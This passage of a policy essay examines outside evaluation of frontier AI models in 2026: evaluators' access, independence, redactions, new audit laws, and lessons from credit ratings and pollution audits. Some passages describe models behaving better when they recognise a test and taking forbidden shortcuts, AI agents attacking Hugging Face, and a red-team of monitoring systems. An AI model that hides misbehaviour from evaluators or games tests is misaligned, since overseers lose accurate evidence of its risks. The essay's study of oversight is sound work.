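An outside evaluation usually begins when the developer invites an evaluator. The two then agree on what the evaluator may examine, for how long and on what terms. The evaluator may get little more than a customer's access to the model, or may also see the model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

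Deeper access matters partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which is why Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues for access to models' internal workings. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If an evaluator sets it 200 tasks and it recognises 180 of them as tests, the evaluator should expect about two shortcuts, all in the other 20 tasks, and would report a rate of 1%. If the model's reasoning shows which tasks it recognised, the evaluator can exclude them and report two shortcuts in 20 tasks, a rate of 10%, though from a very small sample.

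Outside evaluators often get too little access and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper says the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, says that METR, Apollo and even CAISI, the American government's testing office, also lack the access and time they need. A short visit can still be useful if the access is good. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

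Confidentiality terms limit who can know about evaluators' work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This means few colleagues can check their work. But developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

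The developer reviews an outside evaluator's text before publication. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

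### Money, access, staff and outlook

METR has become largely financially independent of AI developers. It relies on donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. However, it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

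Dependence on developers for access is more serious than dependence on funding, because no donor can replace an invitation to examine an unreleased model. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that people at evaluation organisations worry about losing access to models if they speak out. A commenter who rejected the post's criticism of personal ties thought this point was much better. The evidence is anecdotal, but CAISI faces the same problem because it relies on developers to volunteer their models.

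Outside evaluators and AI developers have close personal ties. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. Kwak would expect cultural capture in this setting, but as with bank supervisors, the ties alone don't show that anyone softened a finding.

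Curi also reports that some critics think evaluators, including people at METR, are too close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator who shares this view might exaggerate a risk that the developer would prefer to play down. METR says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems.

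Evaluators' shared outlook probably affects which questions they ask more than what answers they reach. An organisation founded to study loss of control will spend less time on, say, discrimination in hiring, however honest its staff are. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. He may gain business from that criticism, but using more kinds of evaluator would be a sensible response to it.

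### The September promises

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, which people in the field call embedding. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

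- Evaluators should control their own text. Frontier developers should not own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a limited time.
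- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after reaching one.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they helped write the terms for their own work. The first condition is a sensible safeguard, but it favours specialised non-profits over large consultancies, which often have other business with developers. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because a developer can describe almost anything about how it trains models as intellectual property.

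Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive information.

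Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help big companies adopt Anthropic's models. If an evaluation put those companies off, Accenture would lose business too. The Forum's stricter condition would probably disqualify Accenture if the business from this partnership is significant.

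OpenAI began its own programme on 16 November with staff from four organisations, whom it calls "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow tasks, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

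| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six employees of METR | Staff from four organisations |
| Access | Nearly that of the company's own risk assessors | Some internal models and training processes |
| Contact with employees | Interviews with relevant staff | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | After Anthropic's redactions | After OpenAI's redactions |

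Apollo Research, one of the four, says its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. An employee worried about a safety test would therefore have to reveal that worry to the company first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedding exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally.

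### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the start of the programme, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

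The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to NPR, Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

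Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important to an investigation. Outsiders can't judge this case without knowing what the researchers disclosed and exactly what the policies said. Either way, OpenAI's remaining employees now have a reason to be cautious with assessors. The Forum asked developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but its five conditions don't extend that protection to employees who talk to them. Boeing's engineers had a similar problem, because they were supposed to inform the FAA while Boeing controlled their careers.

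### Twice as fast, but on what evidence?

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is a better test of whether an evaluator can publish an unwelcome result. It began on 12 August, before the September promises, and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

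METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that little had changed.

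METR had more information, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, since a rival could use the information to build dangerous models sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

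METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is an improvement on its review of Anthropic's February risk report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Full publication in November might not have settled the question either, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

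### How unwelcome was the result?

METR's headline estimate wasn't especially awkward for Anthropic, because it supported an argument that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Amodei had named this acceleration as his first concern in September and called on the industry to slow down.

According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true of this indicator, but a reader could easily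 have imagined a figure of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met a threshold for such acceleration. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that current models were not the reason. The timing makes it plausible that METR's review had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

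METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) argued that the company's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that automated research carried a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic nevertheless let METR examine its research in August, with far more access to internal data. So at least one developer has continued to cooperate after a bad review, although others may not.

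The assessment also gives some reason to doubt that METR simply found what its staff already believed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.) This doesn't settle the complaint about effective altruism, since people can worry about AI in general and still expect slow progress this year.

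### What the public gains from access

The best argument for close cooperation is that an evaluator without inside access could not have compared Anthropic's public and private reports, or tested its internal monitoring or unreleased models. An evaluator who refused every confidentiality agreement would be more independent in one sense but would know much less.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title. An evaluator may have read thousands of internal documents, but readers who can't see them have to trust the evaluator's judgement. If a second evaluator with the same access reached the opposite conclusion, the public would have no way to choose between them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation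 role with Anthropic.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She gives three reasons. Other developers could try the same safety methods on their own models. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly ones.

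Cotra also doubts that companies' safety claims are precise enough to audit. If a developer says its models are well monitored, an auditor can confirm that a monitoring system exists without learning much about whether it would catch a model trying to hide something. She would prefer that evaluators start by investigating open questions. Her concern applies to the auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord, who will be judging controls before researchers have established what works.

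Cotra cited METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as an example of openness, and wrote that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. That was not true of the Anthropic assessment six weeks later. METR had identified the missing evidence but couldn't supply it or overrule the redactions.

Someone with public authority could read the unredacted version. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. British regulators already have a routine version of this power under CBEST. A regulator could check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing fact without revealing the secret to Anthropic's competitors.

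### Do developers act on the findings?

An independent evaluation can still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to 449 reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

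Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25, or 14%. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

That definition probably misses many repairs. If a university reports that a model gives dangerous advice when a user writes in code, and the developer fixes the fault in its next update without mentioning the university, the study would count that as no response, even though the fix would protect users. OpenAI's work with CAISI shows that developers sometimes fix flaws quickly. The figure of 86% without a response therefore measures public accountability, and the share of findings that developers ignored could be much lower.

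Developers could easily improve the figure by publishing a line about each finding and what they did with it. They have commercial reasons to publicise a repair, so long silences are at least mildly suspicious. But some findings may have been wrong or concerned models that the developer was about to replace, and a company might see little benefit in arguing about them publicly.

Governments seem to have done little to enforce adverse findings. The Belfer study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. METR can publish a criticism of Anthropic, but unlike the supervisors who follow up a CBEST test, it can't make the company fix anything.

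## How should frontier AI evaluations be written, paid for and checked?

Outside evaluators such as METR depend on developers' cooperation, but in 2026 American legislators began to put outside checks into law. Several of the new laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Legislators have paid more attention to who may check AI systems than to who writes the method or hires the checker, although evidence from other industries suggests that who does the hiring matters a great deal.

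### Four proposals

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the US government's testing office, develop its evaluation methods together with developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the proposal line by line and accepts the main argument for writing methods jointly. An evaluation needs access to the model, current methods and skilled people, and developers have most of these. Officials could acquire them over time, but until then they might be testing for last year's dangers.

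OpenAI wants CAISI to measure how fast AI is improving itself, partly from figures that developers supply. Khan worries that whoever designs this measure will decide what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that relies on company-written measures would in practice be "an industry regime". Basel II had a similar weakness, since officials wrote the formula but banks supplied the estimates.

Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, would rather have the government license competing IVOs. Legislators would set one broad standard, that developers adequately reduce the risk of catastrophe, and each IVO would work out how to test for it. This approach is flexible because an IVO can change its method in a week, while an agency usually needs a public consultation to change a binding rule. The government would revoke the licence of any IVO that did poor work. But it would have to notice the poor work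 first, and an IVO that passes a dangerous model could look competent for years.

Khan thinks a public body should at least have the final say over the method, and asks why it shouldn't do the assessments too. Licensing private assessors makes sense when there is too much work for officials, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner than a new private industry, wouldn't depend on fees from the firms they test, and could use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But the staff would be hard to find. Khan says a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects much of the pressure on that budget to come from competing with AI companies for experts. A shortage of staff would matter more under OpenAI's proposal, which would let a developer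 release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it.

Public ownership also exposes the method to political influence. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and it prefers private auditors under public oversight.

The best argument for many evaluators with open methods is that any one team has blind spots. As Kalkar and colleagues note, the field's close ties to developers make shared blind spots more likely. Teams from different backgrounds would look for different faults, and if they published their procedures, outsiders could find the mistakes. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) suggest keeping the test questions secret while publishing how experts write, select and score them. They don't expect competition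 alone to produce enough good tests, because a private test maker pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

These proposals are easy to combine because they cover different jobs. A public body could own the method, take written advice from developers and publish it, and send in several licensed evaluators, though existing laws take a different approach.

### Who writes the criteria under the new laws

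| Law or bill | Position in 2026 | Who needs an assessment | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September | Nobody | The state decides who qualifies as an IVO, and IVOs propose their own methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since 6 July, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The state lists the duties, and each developer writes its own safety framework |
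| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May | Nobody, as the pilot is voluntary | The state sets the risk standards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Large frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI licenses the IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Still in a House committee in September | Very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department sets licensing criteria, and IVOs choose their methods |

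CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the California bill changed a great deal in the legislature. An early version would have let private organisations certify AI models and required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created a state commission to write the standards for assessing AI, but the final law includes neither the commission nor the certification scheme.

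The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for IVOs by January 2028. The agency has to consider existing standards, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An audit that follows a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so they have no guaranteed seat in the drafting.

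Illinois is the only state to require audits. Its law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a repeat.

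The result of an audit depends heavily on the framework that the developer writes for itself. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once a model raises untrained people's success at a dangerous biology task by 50 percentage points. If the developer measures an increase of 35 points, it adds no safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the developer measured properly and followed its own rule, and may recommend improvements, but the developer wouldn't fail the audit even if 50 points was a reckless threshold.

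The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it must also give the report to state officials. Levi and colleagues' summary is less clear about which version they receive. If officials get the full text, they can check the redactions, which nobody in government could do with METR's report on Anthropic.

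Connecticut's pilot is smaller, but the state writes more of the standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the risk standards it sets. Companies whose systems pass get some help defending civil cases.

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released in June. One company or trade group objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", in a comment quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the pair turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which goes further than Illinois. An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*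 (2026). It would therefore decide, in effect, how much risk is acceptable, and could reject the 50-point threshold itself. Commerce would decide who gets a licence and otherwise step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in committee in September. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

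The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides the states before federal evaluation methods exist. Illinois tried to guard against a weaker federal replacement, though Congress could override that protection too. Under the Illinois law, a developer can follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal one requires equally rigorous audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

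### The chance of finding a clean report

California lets the company under assessment pay the independent verification organization (IVO), provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable result, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again next year. Letting developers choose their evaluators can also do harm even when every evaluator is honest.

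Suppose a model has a fault, and each evaluator independently misses it 30% of the time. If an authority assigns one evaluator, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If the developer can commission three reports and use whichever it likes, it fails to get a clean one only when all three evaluators find the fault, so its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If it has to publish all three, the chance that they are all clean is 0.3³, or about 3%.

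The figures rest on the assumption that evaluators make different mistakes. If all three use the same method and miss the same faults, the developer gains nothing by shopping around, but publishing three reports protects the public no better than publishing one. Having a variety of evaluators therefore helps only when the developer can't withhold reports it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, which would make a missing report easy to spot. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement starts. This would help developers fix problems early, but without a recorded plan they could also use it to find a lenient auditor.

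Meta did something similar before it released Llama 4, when it privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score whether a company is choosing among its own models, as Meta was, or among evaluators.

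### What changed when the firm stopped paying

Credit rating agencies are the usual warning against letting companies pay for their own assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling securities paid agencies to rate them, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues blame this arrangement for the top ratings that agencies gave to securities backed by risky mortgages. It can't be the whole explanation, because the agencies also badly underestimated how many mortgages could default at once, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

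In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

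- They assigned the auditors at random, so the plant had no choice.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

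The limits and the measuring procedure were the same for both groups, so better drafting can't explain the difference. But the experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much a common pool would achieve without the repeat measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change might get a smaller improvement.

### Two designs for a common pool

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law compel AI companies to pay fees into a shared fund, in proportion to the evaluation work their systems require. One public or non-profit body would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed administrator would choose an IVO for each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages, whatever it found. A company could object that the chosen IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick another. IVOs couldn't sell advice to the companies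 they evaluate. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, like those the engineers did in Gujarat. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the use of that reserve.

The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is similar. It would accredit auditors, help new ones enter the market and assign them to audits, under direct government oversight. But companies would choose whether to pay the fees, a choice Gujarat's plants did not have. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. An opt-in scheme could still work if insurers or government buyers required an assigned auditor.

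A pool moves the risk of influence to its administrator. A handful of companies would supply most of the money and have good reason to lobby over fees, assignments and the definition of a qualified evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and IVOs out of the administrator's governance and have a public body approve its budget. They concede that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field that would grow under their proposal, but that interest hardly weakens the evidence from Gujarat.

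Illinois could try a pool fairly easily, because its law already lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering that law. If legislators extended the charge to cover the audits, the state could also assign the auditors.

### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave and colleagues built a simulation to study how evaluators affect a whole market. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, several kinds of funder and a news outlet. Each developer's model has a level of ability in each of six areas, including coding, knowledge and safety. A benchmark, or standard test, scores a weighted mix of the six, and each group of customers needs a different mix. Developers gradually learn what the benchmarks reward and invest accordingly. Depending on the run, either fixed rules or language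 models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator.

In the simulation, when the evaluator began selling developers extra attempts at its tests and early information about new ones, the gap between published scores and what customers actually got widened slightly. This happened in both runs that used language models, but two runs are too few to show how large the effect is. The simulation also gave conflicting results on whether paid testing would concentrate the market, so it adds little to the evidence from Gujarat.

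The larger study examined what happened when all 13 benchmarks became private. The gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on ten and widened on three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. To see why the gap could widen, suppose a model scores 60 for medical knowledge and 80 for general reasoning. It would score 67 on a public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and 70 on a private version split evenly between the two, although it is no better at medicine.

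This result depends on Dave and colleagues' assumption that private tests measure a somewhat different mix of skills from public ones. When they kept the mix the same, the pattern disappeared. They haven't shown that real hidden tests differ in this way, and they describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses. It does suggest a cheap check, in which an evaluator compares the skills tested by the secret questions with those listed in the published description.

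### Where the comparison with other industries fails

Gujarat's engineers could check a chimney reading by going back and taking another, but nobody can check the estimated risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened that way. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster would then be 90%, compared with 99% if the evaluator were right, so a decade without one would barely help to show which estimate was correct.

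Smaller failures are more common and could partly replace the missing outcomes. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A regulator could use these reports to see whether developers with good evaluations went on to have fewer or less serious incidents. The comparison would need care, because a developer that watches its models closely will find more to report. The causes of small incidents may also differ from those of a catastrophe.

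AI models sometimes behave better when they are being tested, so a second team that repeats the same test may get the same misleading result. Evaluators could instead compare test results with ordinary use. If a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 1% of test tasks, but the developer's monitoring finds them in 5% of similar real tasks, the test is a poor predictor of real use. Evaluators could also disguise test tasks as routine work. Both checks require access to the developer's records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding records.

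Methods also go out of date much faster than a limit on soot. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's releases at about two months, which means roughly six new models between one yearly audit and the next. Esposito and Zhang describe how a fixed test loses its value:

```
Usefulness of a question = closeness to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)
```

A question is most useful when the best models can only just answer it, or only just fail to. It becomes less useful with exposure, which is the extent to which developers or models could have prepared for it. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, all the leading models answer the same 70 correctly and none can answer another 10, so only 20 help to compare them. If half of those 20 leak into training data, the test still has 100 questions but only 10 useful ones.

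Hidden questions last longer but still have to be replaced, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise steeply as models improve because fewer people can write hard enough questions. An authority could give every method an expiry date and renew it only if someone shows that it still separates safe models from dangerous ones. An expiry date would have helped with the FAA's assumption about pilots' reactions, which lasted half a century.

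The shortage of experts makes all of this harder. A second team can catch a careless first team's mistakes, but if both teams trained at the same company, they may overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues take a remedy from forensic science, where laboratories test their own analysts by slipping prepared samples into ordinary casework. An authority could similarly plant known faults in a model and give it to evaluators without telling them that it is a trial. If an evaluator finds seven faults out of ten, the authority has a first estimate of that evaluator's miss rate, though the true rate could be higher because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The administrator of a pool could use the results to send more work to evaluators who do well, without waiting for a disaster to identify them.
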